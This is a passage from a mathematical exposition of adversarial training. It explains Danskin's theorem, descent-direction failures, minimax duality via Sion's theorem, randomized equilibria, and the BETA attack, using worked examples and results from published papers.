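- ∇_w H(w, v) is continuous in w and v together.

Write V(w) for the set of all worst perturbations at w. The directional derivative G′(w; u) is the slope of G as the weights start to move from w in the direction u. Formally, it is the limit of (G(w + tu) − G(w))/t as t shrinks to 0 through positive values. Under the three hypotheses this limit exists, and

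G′(w; u) = max over v in V(w) of u·∇_w H(w, v).

The theorem does not require S to be convex, so it also covers attacks that change a few pixels or substitute words. For n examples, the perturbation set is Sⁿ instead of S.

One half of the proof is immediate. If v is a worst perturbation at w, then G(w + tu) is at least H(w + tu, v), and the two are equal at t = 0, so G rises at least as steeply as the loss at v. For the other half, let v_t be a worst perturbation at w + tu. Since H(w, v_t) can't exceed G(w),

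G(w + tu) − G(w) ≤ H(w + tu, v_t) − H(w, v_t).

Because S is compact, a subsequence of the v_t converges to some v in S as t shrinks to 0. By continuity, this v is a worst perturbation at w. Along this subsequence, the right-hand side divided by t converges to u·∇_w H(w, v), which is one of the slopes in the maximum.

If there is only one worst perturbation v*, the maximum has a single term, so G has an ordinary gradient, ∇_w H(w, v*). This gradient has no extra term for the change in v* as w changes. For example, let H(w, v) = wv − v²/2 and S = [−1, 1]. For w between −1 and 1, the worst perturbation is v* = w, so G(w) = w²/2, whose derivative is w. Differentiating H with respect to w while holding v fixed at v* also gives w. The two agree because the derivative of H with respect to v is zero at v*, so the change in v* has no first-order effect on the loss.

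Mądry and colleagues gave this justification for training on adversarial examples as if they were ordinary data. Having several worst perturbations is not a problem as long as G has a gradient at w. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) proves that if v is an optimal adversary at w, the gradients of G and H(·, v) at w are equal whenever both exist. This is because G(w′) − H(w′, v) is never negative and equals 0 at w′ = w, so its gradient there must be zero.

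When the adversary chooses a probability distribution over perturbations, the set of allowed distributions may not be compact. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) adds assumptions to recover the same training rule.

### Why one worst perturbation is not enough

Mądry and colleagues also drew the stronger conclusion, as a corollary, that any nonzero negative gradient at a worst perturbation is a descent direction for G, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers G. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false.

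The regression with one weight already contradicts it. At r = 0.5 and w = 1, the perturbations −0.5 and 0.5 are equally bad. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is −0.5 at the first and 1.5 at the second. By Danskin's theorem, the slope of G is the larger of the two slopes in each direction:

| Direction | Slope of the loss at v = −0.5 | Slope of the loss at v = 0.5 | Slope of G |
|---|---|---|---|
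| Increase w | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Decrease w | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The weight w = 1 already minimizes G, so moving it in either direction increases G. With a step size of 0.1, a gradient descent step at v = −0.5 moves the weight to 1.05, and one at v = 0.5 moves it to 0.85. Both steps raise G from 0.25 to 0.33.

The proof wrongly infers the sign of a slope. Mądry and colleagues found that the slope of G in the direction of the gradient was positive and concluded that G must fall in the opposite direction. That follows for a function with an ordinary gradient, but at a kink the slopes in two opposite directions can both be positive.

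Someone could object that at a minimum no direction works, so the example is unfair to the corollary. The counterexample of Latorre and colleagues doesn't have this weakness. Take two weights, two vectors a and b of length 1 at an angle of 120°, and S = [0, 1], with the loss

H(w, v) = v(a·w) + (1 − v)(b·w) − v(1 − v).

The loss is convex in v, so the worst perturbation is 0 or 1 and G(w) = max(a·w, b·w). At w = 0 both are worst, with gradients b and a. A step of size η along −b lowers b·w by η but raises a·w by η/2, so G rises by η/2, whatever the step size. A step along −a fails in the same way. But a step along −(a + b) lowers both terms, and G falls by η/2. (The counterexample works for any angle strictly between 90° and 180°; 120° keeps the numbers simple.)

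Under Danskin's hypotheses G is locally Lipschitz, which means that near any point it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Such functions have a gradient at almost every point, and the corollary's conclusion is correct wherever G has a nonzero gradient. Weights picked at random would therefore practically never be a counterexample. But training minimizes a maximum, which tends to drive the weights towards points where two perturbations tie for the largest loss, and near a tie a step of normal length jumps over the kink in G. In the regression, a step of size 0.1 from w = 0.99 moves the weight to 1.04 and raises G from 0.255 to 0.314, even though G has a gradient at 0.99.

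Near ties for the worst-case perturbation seem to be common in image classifiers, since PGD searches from different starting points end far apart with similar losses. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* shows the same pattern, with losses much higher than on the clean image.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues proposed a replacement, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It is the direction u of length 1 that minimizes the slope of G:

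min over ‖u‖₂ = 1 of max over v in V(w) of u·∇_w H(w, v).

Let g be the point nearest to 0 in the convex hull of the gradients at all worst perturbations. If g isn't 0, G falls fastest in the direction −g/‖g‖₂, with slope −‖g‖₂. Every point g′ of the hull satisfies g·g′ ≥ ‖g‖₂², so the loss at every worst perturbation falls at least that fast in this direction. If g is 0, no direction lowers G to first order. In the example with two weights, g is (a + b)/2, which has length ½. In the regression, g is 0 because ¾·(−0.5) + ¼·1.5 = 0, so the weight stays where it is.

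V(w) can be infinite, and no program can list all its elements for a neural network. DDi therefore uses a finite number M of adversarial examples. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes, it looks for the best weighted average of their gradients. Each extra example requires another search to find it and another gradient computation.

On CIFAR-10, DDi made networks robust faster than PGD training did in the early stages, and training was more stable. Latorre and colleagues obtained this result with smooth activation functions and without batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread over the current batch. PGD training still did better on the more usual networks with ReLUs and batch normalization, and they write that current theory can't explain why. In a lecture in *Mathematics of Data*, Cevher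 (2023), a co-author of the DDi paper, concedes that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

There are two plausible reasons for that. A weight update averages the gradients of many images, so the rest can outweigh a bad direction from one image. PGD also starts from a new random point each time it processes an image, so over several epochs the updates mix gradients from several near-worst perturbations, roughly as DDi does in a single step. Neither reason explains why PGD is better. Batch normalization complicates the theory further, because each image's output then depends on the other images in the batch and the loss no longer splits into one term per image.

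### Steps that raise the loss can still converge

For some models the failure of descent does little damage. Suppose H is convex in w for every v, as it is for linear models with the usual losses. Then the gradient g at any worst perturbation is a subgradient of G, which means that

G(w′) ≥ G(w) + g·(w′ − w) for every w′.

The proof is that G(w′) is at least H(w′, v), which by convexity lies on or above its tangent at w. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the full theorem, in which the set of all subgradients is the convex hull of the gradients at all worst perturbations. In the regression at w = 1, this set is the interval from −0.5 to 1.5, which contains 0, so w = 1 is the minimum.

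A subgradient step may raise the loss, but it brings the weights closer to the best ones if it is short enough. If w° minimizes G and η is the step size, then

‖w − ηg − w°‖₂² ≤ ‖w − w°‖₂² − 2η(G(w) − G(w°)) + η²‖g‖₂².

While G(w) is above its minimum, the middle term outweighs the last one for small η. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) relies on this property when the worst perturbation isn't unique. The step size has to shrink for the weights to converge. With a constant step size of 0.1, the regression weight rises past 1 in steps of about 0.05, falls back by about 0.17, and then starts rising again.

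Convexity in w also limits the effect of an inexact search. If the search finds a perturbation whose loss is within ξ of the maximum, the subgradient inequality still holds with G(w) − ξ in place of G(w). The search error then adds at most ξ to the robust loss that subgradient descent can reach.

### Approximate searches and kinks in the network

Neural networks are not convex in their weights, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so a small error in the loss can mean a large error in the gradient. In the regression at w = 1.01, the worst perturbation is 0.5, with a loss of 0.265 and a gradient of 1.55. The perturbation −0.5 has a loss of 0.245, only 8% lower, but its gradient is −0.50. If the search returns −0.5, a gradient descent step increases w, although decreasing w would reduce the worst-case loss.

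A bad search can also stop training, as Liang and colleagues show with a single-weight ReLU model. The same thing happens when the loss is ReLU(wv), with w = 1 and v in S = [−1, 1]. The worst perturbation is v = 1, where the gradient with respect to w is 1. For any negative v, the loss is zero and flat, so a gradient search that starts there never moves, and the weight update is zero.

Mądry and colleagues answered that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set S′ inside S, so the step still reduces the loss against an adversary confined to S′. That is right when the maximum over S′ is unique, but S′ changes from step to step, and lowering the loss in one part of S can raise it in another, as in the example with the vectors a and b. Their experiments are better evidence, since the loss on the perturbations that PGD found fell steadily throughout training on both MNIST and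 CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues also grant that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when the search is inexact, and rely on good results in practice.

ReLUs break another of the theorem's hypotheses, because they have no derivative at 0. Mądry and colleagues dismissed this on the ground that the problematic points have measure zero and so never come up. For an ordinary image that is reasonable, but the adversary chooses the input, and the maximum of a ReLU network often lies exactly on a kink. The tent function is an example. Let one weight shift its peak:

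H(w, v) = ReLU(v + 1) − 2·ReLU(v − w) + ReLU(v − 1), with S = [−2, 2].

For w near 0, the only worst perturbation is v = w, at the tip of the tent, and G(w) = 1 + w, so G has slope 1. But the derivative of H with respect to w is 0 just to the left of the tip and 2 just to the right. At the tip itself, a program that takes the derivative of ReLU at 0 to be 0, as PyTorch does, also computes a derivative of 0 for H. The training step is therefore wrong however good the search is, even though the worst perturbation is unique and G is smooth near w = 0. If searches end on the left and on the right about equally often, the errors average out.

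Liang and colleagues use a version of Danskin's theorem for such losses. It replaces the gradient with the Clarke subdifferential, which at a kink is the convex hull of the limits of nearby gradients. In the example, this is the interval from 0 to 2. The interval contains the correct slope, but the theorem doesn't identify which point to use.

Danskin's theorem also requires the search and the weight update to use the same loss, but there are good reasons to use different ones. Suppose the first of four classes is correct. One perturbation gives the classes probabilities of 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0, and another gives 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first causes an error, but the second has the higher cross-entropy loss, 1.35 against 0.71, so a search that maximizes cross-entropy selects it. BETA (best targeted attack), which Cevher presents in both sets of lecture slides, searches for the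 perturbation that raises a wrong class furthest above the correct one, and then trains on the cross-entropy at that perturbation. The theorem therefore doesn't cover BETA, though it nearly covers PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy against 40-step PGD during training was 45.2% with BETA and 45.9% with PGD training. At the end of training, it was 45.0% with BETA but only 39.5% with PGD training.

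### What strong concavity restores

Most of these problems disappear if S is convex and the loss is strongly concave in v. Strong concavity means that, for some μ > 0, the loss curves downwards at least as much as −μ‖v‖₂²/2. There can then be only one worst perturbation, because if there were two, the point halfway between them would have a higher loss. So G has a gradient everywhere if Danskin's hypotheses hold.

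An approximate search also becomes safe. Let v̂ be the perturbation it returns and c(v̂) its Frank-Wolfe gap. Strong concavity gives

‖v̂ − v*‖₂ ≤ √(c(v̂)/μ).

If ∇_w H changes by at most L times the distance v moves, the error in the weight gradient is at most L√(c(v̂)/μ). Wang and colleagues use this idea to prove that if the search stops at a small gap, adversarial training converges to within a tolerance determined by that gap.

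Finally, G becomes smooth. If H is β-smooth in the weights, G is smooth with constant at most β + L²/μ. The second term arises because the worst perturbation moves as the weights change. For example, if the loss is wv − μv²/2 with v in [−1, 1], then G is w²/(2μ) for |w| ≤ μ and |w| − μ/2 otherwise. Its graph is a V with a rounded tip, where the curvature is 1/μ. As μ shrinks to 0, the tip sharpens into the kink of |w|.

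If the loss is concave but not strictly concave in the perturbation v, subtracting μ‖v‖₂²/2 from it makes the worst-case loss G differentiable. The subtraction lowers G by at most μr²/2, where r is the largest Euclidean norm of any perturbation in the set. For a set that is symmetric about zero and has diameter ρ, this bound equals μρ²/8. A larger set needs a smaller μ to approximate the original G equally well, and a smaller μ makes the new G less smooth.

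Strong concavity over all of S is unrealistic for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss dips between the end points of PGD runs, which can't happen if the loss is concave.

### Large steps

Most theory of the outer problem assumes very small steps, which hide the jumps across kinks. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study gradient descent with constant steps of any size. Their main case is logistic regression against an ℓ∞ adversary, where the inner maximum has an exact formula, so only the outer problem is left. The term r‖w‖₁ gives the robust loss a kink wherever a weight is zero.

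If some linear classifier gets every example right under every allowed perturbation, the direction of the weights converges to the robust max-margin direction for every constant step size. An earlier proof, by Li and colleagues in 2020, required a step size exponentially small in the square root of the number of inputs. Two examples with the same label, at (½, ¼) and (½, ½), illustrate the result for r = ¼. Ordinary training approaches the direction (2, 1). Adversarial training approaches (1, 0) and ignores the second input, which the adversary can cancel completely in the first example. Convergence is extremely slow. After t steps, the distance from the final direction is of order ln ln t / ln t. For these two examples, the distance is asymptotically equal to ln ln t / ln t, which is still 0.19 after a million steps.

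The robust loss behaves worse than the direction. Feng and Paudice prove that the robust loss lacks two properties that the loss has in ordinary logistic regression on separable data. The ordinary loss may go up and down at first but eventually falls at every step, and a well-chosen large step size brings it down to about 1/T² after T steps. For every number of steps T above 64/r, with r below 2, Feng and Paudice construct a data set on which the robust loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on r, whatever the step size. If training continues forever, the robust loss goes up infinitely often.

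The construction uses a single example with one input equal to 2 and 16T⁴ tiny inputs, each smaller than r. The best classifier uses only the large input. But each tiny input's weight keeps jumping back and forth across zero, like the weight in the regression, and together these jumps raise the loss by more than the large input lowers it. Since T must exceed 32, the example needs more than 16 million inputs, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The construction rules out a guarantee for all data sets, but on any fixed data set the loss still falls roughly like 1/t.

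Feng and Paudice also trained several kinds of neural network on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set for each step. They tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction of weight space. Gradient descent with step size η diverges on a quadratic loss if the sharpness is above 2/η. In ordinary training of neural networks, sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and stays near that level. In adversarial training, it rose at first and then gradually fell to well below 2/η. Random perturbations didn't have this effect, so the decline isn't simply a result of the data changing at every step.

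A model with two weights, a and b, behaves similarly. Its loss grows with the size of (a + v)b, where the adversary chooses v with |v| ≤ r. Without an adversary, any point with a = 0 or b = 0 is a minimum, and gradient descent from suitable starting points ends with sharpness close to 2/η. With an adversary, only points with b = 0 are minima, and the final sharpness is on the order of η + r².

In their neural network experiments, Feng and Paudice held the adversarial examples fixed while measuring sharpness, because differentiating through the search for them would take too much computation. Their measurements therefore correspond to β and leave out the L²/μ term, so a low sharpness doesn't rule out kinks in G.

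## When the order of minimizing and maximizing does not matter

The robust loss G(w) gives the adversary the last move, because it chooses a perturbation after it has seen the weights. Suppose instead that the adversary had to choose first, and someone then trained the model on the perturbed examples. The highest loss the adversary could secure would be

max over v in S of (min over w of H(w, v)).

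This is the max-min value. Adversarial training minimizes G and so aims for the min-max value, which has the two operations in the opposite order. (For n examples, read Sⁿ for S. If no weights reach the lowest loss, "min" means the limit that the losses approach.)

Moving second can't hurt. For any weights w and any perturbation v,

min over w′ of H(w′, v) ≤ H(w, v) ≤ max over v′ in S of H(w, v′).

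The left side depends only on v and the right side only on w, so the largest value of the left side, the max-min value, is at most the smallest value of the right side, the min-max value. The difference between them is the duality gap, which measures how much the adversary gains from knowing the weights.

A saddle point is a pair (w*, v*) with

H(w*, v) ≤ H(w*, v*) ≤ H(w, v*) for every w and every v in S.

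At a saddle point (w*, v*), neither side gains by changing only its own choice, so the point is a pure Nash equilibrium. The min-max and max-min values both equal H(w*, v*), and the gap between them is zero. If v* were known and only one weight vector minimized H(w, v*), ordinary training on a fixed data set of examples perturbed by v* would produce the robust model, but v* is difficult to find.

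An approximate saddle point is still useful. Lowy and Razaviyayn define an α-saddle point as a pair (ŵ, v̂) for which G(ŵ) exceeds min over w of H(w, v̂) by at most α. The robust loss of ŵ is then within α of the best possible. They cite a theorem of Maurice Sion for this step, but the inequality above is enough, since min over w of H(w, v̂) can't exceed the min-max value. They need Sion's theorem only to show that such pairs exist. For every pair, the difference between G(ŵ) and min over w of H(w, v̂) is at least the duality gap, so α can't be smaller than the gap.

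### Sion's theorem

John von Neumann proved the first theorem of this kind in 1928, for games in which each player has finitely many options and may choose among them at random. Sion's version, from 1958, covers the game of adversarial training under these conditions:

- S is convex and compact.
- The set of allowed weights is convex. It may be unbounded.
- For fixed w, the loss is continuous and quasi-concave in v, meaning that for every level c the perturbations with a loss of at least c form a convex set.
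- For fixed v, the loss is continuous and quasi-convex in w, meaning that for every level c the weights with a loss of at most c form a convex set.

The duality gap is then zero. Every concave function is quasi-concave, and so is every increasing or decreasing function of a linear one.

A proof shows what each property of S contributes. Suppose the min-max value is above some level c, and let A(w) be the set of perturbations in S with a loss of at least c at weights w. Then no A(w) is empty. If a single perturbation belongs to every A(w), the adversary can choose it first and guarantee a loss of at least c whatever the weights, so the max-min value is at least c.

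Take two weight vectors w₁ and w₂, and suppose that A(w₁) and A(w₂) don't overlap. Let w move along the segment from w₁ to w₂. Quasi-convexity in w implies that every perturbation in A(w) belongs to A(w₁) or A(w₂). Because S is convex and the loss is quasi-concave in v, A(w) is convex and therefore in one piece, so it lies entirely in A(w₁) or entirely in A(w₂). As w moves from w₁ to w₂, A(w) must therefore switch from lying in A(w₁) to lying in A(w₂) at some point. But at every w some perturbation has a loss strictly above c, and by continuity its loss stays above c for slightly different weights. That perturbation therefore stays in A(w), so A(w) can't switch. This contradiction shows that A(w₁) and A(w₂) must overlap.

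By induction, this extends to any finite number of weight vectors. It then extends to all weight vectors because S is compact, and closed subsets of a compact set have a point in common if every finite group of them does.

The theorem can fail if S is not compact. Let the loss be log(1 + exp(v − w)), where v and w can each take any value from 0 upwards. Whichever variable is chosen second can be made much larger than the first, so the min-max value is infinite and the max-min value is 0. This happens even though S is convex and the loss has the shape the theorem requires in both variables. If v can't exceed some r, both values are 0.

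### A loss that is linear in the perturbation

Suppose a linear classifier has the loss −y·w·(x + v), averaged over n examples, plus a weight penalty (μ/2)‖w‖₂² with μ > 0. The perturbation set S is the ℓ₂ ball of radius r. The loss is linear in the perturbations and convex in the weights, so Sion's theorem applies, and the min-max and max-min values both have short formulas.

Write m for the average of yᵢxᵢ. The perturbations affect the loss only through the average of yᵢvᵢ, so the adversary can move m to any point m′ within distance r. If it moves first, the model's best answer is w = m′/μ, which gives a loss of −‖m′‖₂²/(2μ). The adversary therefore wants m′ to be as short as possible and moves m straight towards 0. When ‖m‖₂ is at least r, the max-min value is

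−(‖m‖₂ − r)²/(2μ).

If the model moves first, the robust loss is

G(w) = −w·m + r‖w‖₂ + (μ/2)‖w‖₂².

The minimum is at w* = (1 − r/‖m‖₂)·m/μ, which is m shortened by r and then divided by μ. The value there is the same as before. For example, if m = (3, 4), r = 1 and μ = 2, then w* = (1.2, 1.6) and both values are −4. Without an adversary, the best weights would be (1.5, 2), with a loss of −6.25.

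If ‖m‖₂ is smaller than r, the best weights are 0, and the min-max and max-min values are both 0. At the saddle point, the adversary moves m exactly to 0, using only part of its budget. Using the full budget would give the same loss at w = 0, but it would move m past 0, and the model could then lower the loss by changing its weights.

### Filling in the set

Logistic regression with a single input shows that the order can matter when S is not convex. Let x = 0 and y = 1, so the loss with weight w and perturbation v is log(1 + exp(−wv)), and let S contain only −1 and 1. If w is chosen first, the adversary can make wv negative for any nonzero w, so the best weight is 0 and the min-max value is log 2, about 0.69. If v is chosen first, a large enough weight with the same sign as v brings the loss arbitrarily close to 0, so the max-min value is 0 and the gap is log 2.

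Now let S be the convex hull of the previous set, which is the interval [−1, 1]. The min-max value stays at log 2, because taking the convex hull doesn't change the robust loss when the loss is convex in v. But an adversary that moves first can now choose v = 0, which makes the loss log 2 whatever the weight. The max-min value therefore rises to log 2, equal to the min-max value.

Sion's theorem covers this example even though the loss isn't concave in v, because for each weight the loss is monotone in v and therefore quasi-concave. For a linear classifier in any number of dimensions, the loss on one training example is also quasi-concave in the perturbation, because the perturbations with a loss above a given level are the part of S on one side of a flat boundary.

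An average over several examples is usually not quasi-concave in the whole list of perturbations, so the theorem no longer applies. A saddle point may still exist. Suppose the loss is convex in w, some w* minimizes G over all possible weights, and w* has only one worst perturbation v*. By Danskin's theorem, G and H(w, v*) have the same gradient in w at w*. This gradient is zero because w* minimizes G, so by convexity w* also minimizes H(w, v*), and (w*, v*) is a saddle point. This argument covers logistic regression against an ℓ₂ ball whenever a nonzero w* minimizes G. For losses that are convex in w, a gap can therefore arise only if the best weights have several worst perturbations, or if no best weights exist.

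### An adversary that flips a coin

The regression with one weight has such a tie. Its loss is (1 − w(1 + v))², and at r = 0.5 the best weight is w = 1, where the perturbations −0.5 and 0.5 both give a loss of 0.25. If the adversary chooses v first, the best weight is w = 1/(1 + v), which fits the perturbed example perfectly and gives a loss of 0. The min-max value is therefore 0.25 and the max-min value is 0, even though S = [−0.5, 0.5] is convex and compact.

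The problem here is the shape of the loss, which is not quasi-concave in the perturbation v. At w = 1 the loss equals v², so the perturbations with a loss of at least 0.16 form two separate intervals, one at each end of S. Changing S would not help unless it were shrunk to a point.

The adversary can close the gap by choosing at random. Let it play 0.5 with probability 1/4 and −0.5 with probability 3/4, and let the model know these probabilities but not the outcome. The expected loss is

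¼(1 − 1.5w)² + ¾(1 − 0.5w)² = 0.25 + 0.75(w − 1)²,

so the model can do no better than 0.25, at w = 1. The probabilities have to be right. With a fair coin, the model could answer w = 0.8 and reduce the expected loss to 0.2. The right probabilities are those that make the average gradient zero at w = 1.

### Distributions over a compact set

The same repair works for any compact S and any loss that is continuous and convex in w. The adversary chooses a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over S, instead of a single perturbation. The set of these distributions is convex even if S isn't, because a weighted average of two distributions is another distribution. It is also compact, in the sense that every sequence of distributions over S has a subsequence along which the expected value of every continuous function converges to its expected value under a single limiting distribution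 over S. The expected loss is linear in the distribution and hence concave. Sion's theorem therefore applies to the enlarged game, which has zero gap.

In the logistic example with S = {−1, 1}, the adversary can guarantee an expected loss of at least log 2 by choosing −1 or 1 with equal probability. In general, if some weights minimize the worst-case loss and the loss is differentiable in w, the adversary needs to randomize over at most p + 1 perturbations against a model with p weights. This is because, at the minimizing weights, zero is a weighted average of at most p + 1 of the loss gradients in w at the worst perturbations.

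If S is a finite list of k perturbations, the adversary chooses a list of k probabilities, one for each perturbation. This is a standard way to fit a discrete set, such as word substitutions, into theorems that assume a convex one, and Lowy and Razaviyayn mention that discrete problems can be transformed to meet their conditions. For a single example, the set of probability lists has Euclidean diameter √2, which does not depend on the original ρ or on how far apart the perturbations are. The difference in loss between perturbations matters instead.

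Mixing can raise the max-min value but does not change the min-max value, because randomness doesn't help an adversary that already knows the weights. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* trains networks against distributions of perturbations. For the same reason, the best distribution would otherwise collapse onto a single point, so the method adds a reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Over 100 test images, adversarial examples drawn from the learned distributions were on average 1.95 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with 1.56 for examples from PGD with random restarts. The two kinds of examples were about equally damaging.

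### When the classifier has to randomize too

Choosing a model's weights at random doesn't help when the loss is convex in w, because the average of several weight vectors does at least as well as a random choice among them. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, and neither is the 0-1 loss. Meunier and colleagues illustrate the nonconvex case with three points on a line. Half the data are at 0 and have the label −1. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, all with the label +1. The adversary can move each point by up to 1. There are two classifiers: f₁ predicts +1 only to the left of −½, and f₂ predicts +1 only to the right of ½.

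Each classifier misclassifies a quarter of the data without an adversary, and all of it against an adversary that knows which classifier it faces. This adversary moves the positive points to 0, and the negative points to −1 against f₁ or to 1 against f₂.

Suppose the model now picks f₁ or f₂ by a coin toss after the attack. The positive points are still always misclassified, but wherever the adversary moves the negative points, it fools at most one of the two classifiers. The expected error is ½ + ½·½ = ¾. The adversary must also randomize. If it always moved the negative points to 1, the model could switch to f₁ and have an error of only ½. By moving them to −1 or 1 with equal probability, the adversary keeps the error at ¾ whichever classifier the model uses. Neither side can then improve by changing its strategy alone, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium.

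Their general theorem states that the gap is zero when both sides may randomize, for every bounded, upper semicontinuous loss, including the 0-1 loss if a score of zero counts as an error. The adversary chooses a perturbed version of the whole data distribution. These perturbed distributions form a convex, compact set because no point may move further than r, and the expected loss is linear in each side's distribution. An adversary that moves first has a best attack. A best mixture of classifiers may not exist, but mixtures can come arbitrarily close to the optimum, and an exact equilibrium exists if there are only finitely many classifiers to mix.

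The theorem doesn't extend to arbitrary discontinuous losses. Sion and Philip Wolfe constructed a game with a discontinuous payoff in which both players choose numbers between 0 and 1 and may randomize, but the min-max and max-min values still differ.

An attack designed without seeing the classifier can therefore, in theory, do as much damage to the best mixture as one tailored to it. It also follows that if the model must use a single, predictable classifier while the adversary may randomize, the duality gap exactly equals the amount by which the best mixture beats the best single classifier. With only f₁ and f₂ to choose from, the gap is 1 − ¾ = ¼.

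However, the three-point example makes randomness look more necessary than it is. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers −1 is wrong on only half the data, which is better than the mixture. Randomizing helps in the example because Meunier and colleagues compare only f₁, f₂ and their combinations, which leaves out better classifiers such as this one.

Pydi and Jog (2022) show in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that this is more than a quirk of the example. They study classification into two classes under the 0-1 loss and let the classifier assign any region of the input space to either class. When the inputs are lists of numbers, the game then has a pure equilibrium, so the model can do without randomness. The value of the game is the largest Bayes error the adversary can create, where the Bayes error of two overlapping classes is the smallest error any classifier can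 have on them. In the three-point example, the adversary moves the positive points to 0, where they can't be told apart from the negative ones, and the Bayes error is ½. The constant classifier achieves exactly that. (Their adversary chooses perturbed distributions, so it may still split the data at one point among several destinations.)

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They prove that no equilibrium exists if both sides are deterministic, and that some randomized classifier outperforms any given deterministic one. The results differ because their adversary is regularized. As Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) explain in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, this means that it doesn't attack when the attack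 wouldn't change the prediction. With this adversary, the three-point example no longer has an equilibrium at ½. Against a constant classifier, the adversary would leave the positive points where they are, and the model could then improve by learning to recognize them.

A neural network of fixed size can't represent every region, so a mixture of networks may still beat a single one. How much it helps in practice is uncertain. Pinot and colleagues report 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a randomized classifier under a version of PGD adapted to it, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks at r = 8/255 and gained a little more than 1 percentage point, but two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four took about twelve times as long. Meunier and colleagues kept the better of two runs for each setting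 and say that precise conclusions are difficult. Both sets of results could overstate the mixture's robustness if the attack searched poorly for perturbations that fool several networks at once.

Finding an equilibrium is also harder than proving that one exists. Restricting the adversary to a convex, compact set helps the proof, but *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) points out that several algorithms for finding mixed equilibria work only on spaces without such a restriction.

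### Best responses that never settle

Alternating between the adversary and the model can fail to find a saddle point, even when one exists and the loss satisfies every condition of Sion's theorem. In this procedure, the adversary finds the worst perturbations for the current weights, the model retrains completely on the perturbed data, and the cycle repeats.

The linear loss from earlier is enough to show it. Take one weight, an average of m = 0.5, a radius of r = 1 and μ = 1. Since m is smaller than r, the saddle point is at w = 0, where the robust loss is 0. Taking turns gives:

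| Round | Weight after training | G(w) | Average after the next attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.875 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.875 | 1.5 |

The adversary always pushes the average past zero, so the weight changes sign, and the adversary then pushes the other way. The weight alternates between −0.5 and 1.5 forever. With m = 2, the adversary can't push the average past zero, and the procedure reaches the saddle point w = 1 after one round.

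Balcan and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear classifier with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), a weight penalty and an ℓ∞ adversary. They assume that the inputs are independent given the label, and that the i-th input has an average of mᵢ for one class and −mᵢ for the other. They call an input non-robust if |mᵢ| ≤ r. A nonzero weight on such an input becomes zero or changes sign at the next step. If a data set has one informative robust input and enough weak non-robust ones, and the weight penalty is large enough, the weights never converge.

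The game nevertheless has a pure equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same weights, which are zero for all non-robust inputs. As with the linear loss, the equilibrium perturbation doesn't use the whole budget. It shifts each non-robust input just far enough to make its average zero for both classes, so the model learns nothing from it. Balcan and colleagues stress that their game is not convex-concave, so the usual theorems don't apply. But an equilibrium exists even without their assumptions about the data, because the robust loss is convex in w and has a minimum, and a subgradient version of the earlier argument from Danskin's theorem then produces a saddle point. The assumptions force the weights of non-robust inputs to zero.

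For linear models, substituting the exact formula for the worst perturbation and minimizing G directly avoids the cycle. Balcan and colleagues compared the two procedures on artificial data with one robust input, which agreed with the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak non-robust ones. The classifier trained by taking turns reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack, while the one trained by minimizing G directly reached 70% on both. When they trained linear classifiers to tell 0s from 1s on MNIST at r = 64/255, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 20% with taking turns and about 80% with direct minimization.

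Those MNIST runs took five gradient steps between attacks. With only one step, the two procedures did about equally well, but adding a second made the turn-taking version 10 percentage points worse. Danskin's theorem explains this, because a single step at the current worst perturbation follows the gradient of G wherever G has one, while later steps follow an outdated loss. Ordinary adversarial training searches for new perturbations before every weight update. The failure of best responses is therefore a reason not to reuse adversarial examples for too long, but it doesn't show that standard training cycles.

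### Is the game zero-sum at all?

All these results assume that the adversary gains exactly what the model loses. Alexander Robey, Fabian Latorre and three colleagues, including Cevher, argue in the paper that introduced the BETA attack that this assumption misdescribes adversarial training in practice. The true objective for both sides is the classification error, but training replaces it with cross-entropy, a surrogate loss that has useful gradients and bounds the error from above, up to a constant factor.

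For the model this replacement is sound, because lowering an upper bound on the number of errors limits the errors. But as the earlier example with four classes showed, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may cause no error even when another one does. This can happen more easily with more classes, because a correct prediction among K classes can have a cross-entropy of up to ln K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

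In BETA, the model still minimizes cross-entropy, but the adversary maximizes the negative margin, which is the network's score for a wrong class minus its score for the correct one. Robey and colleagues prove that if the maximum over all wrong classes and all of S is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error, and otherwise no perturbation in S does. The negative margin is differentiable wherever the network is, so PGD can search for its maximum, although with ten classes this takes nine searches per image, one for each wrong class.

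When the model and the adversary have different objectives, there is no longer a single function H to minimize and maximize in either order, so the duality gap is no longer defined and Sion's theorem does not apply. The problem becomes bilevel, which means the learner chooses the model's parameters first, taking into account how the adversary will respond.

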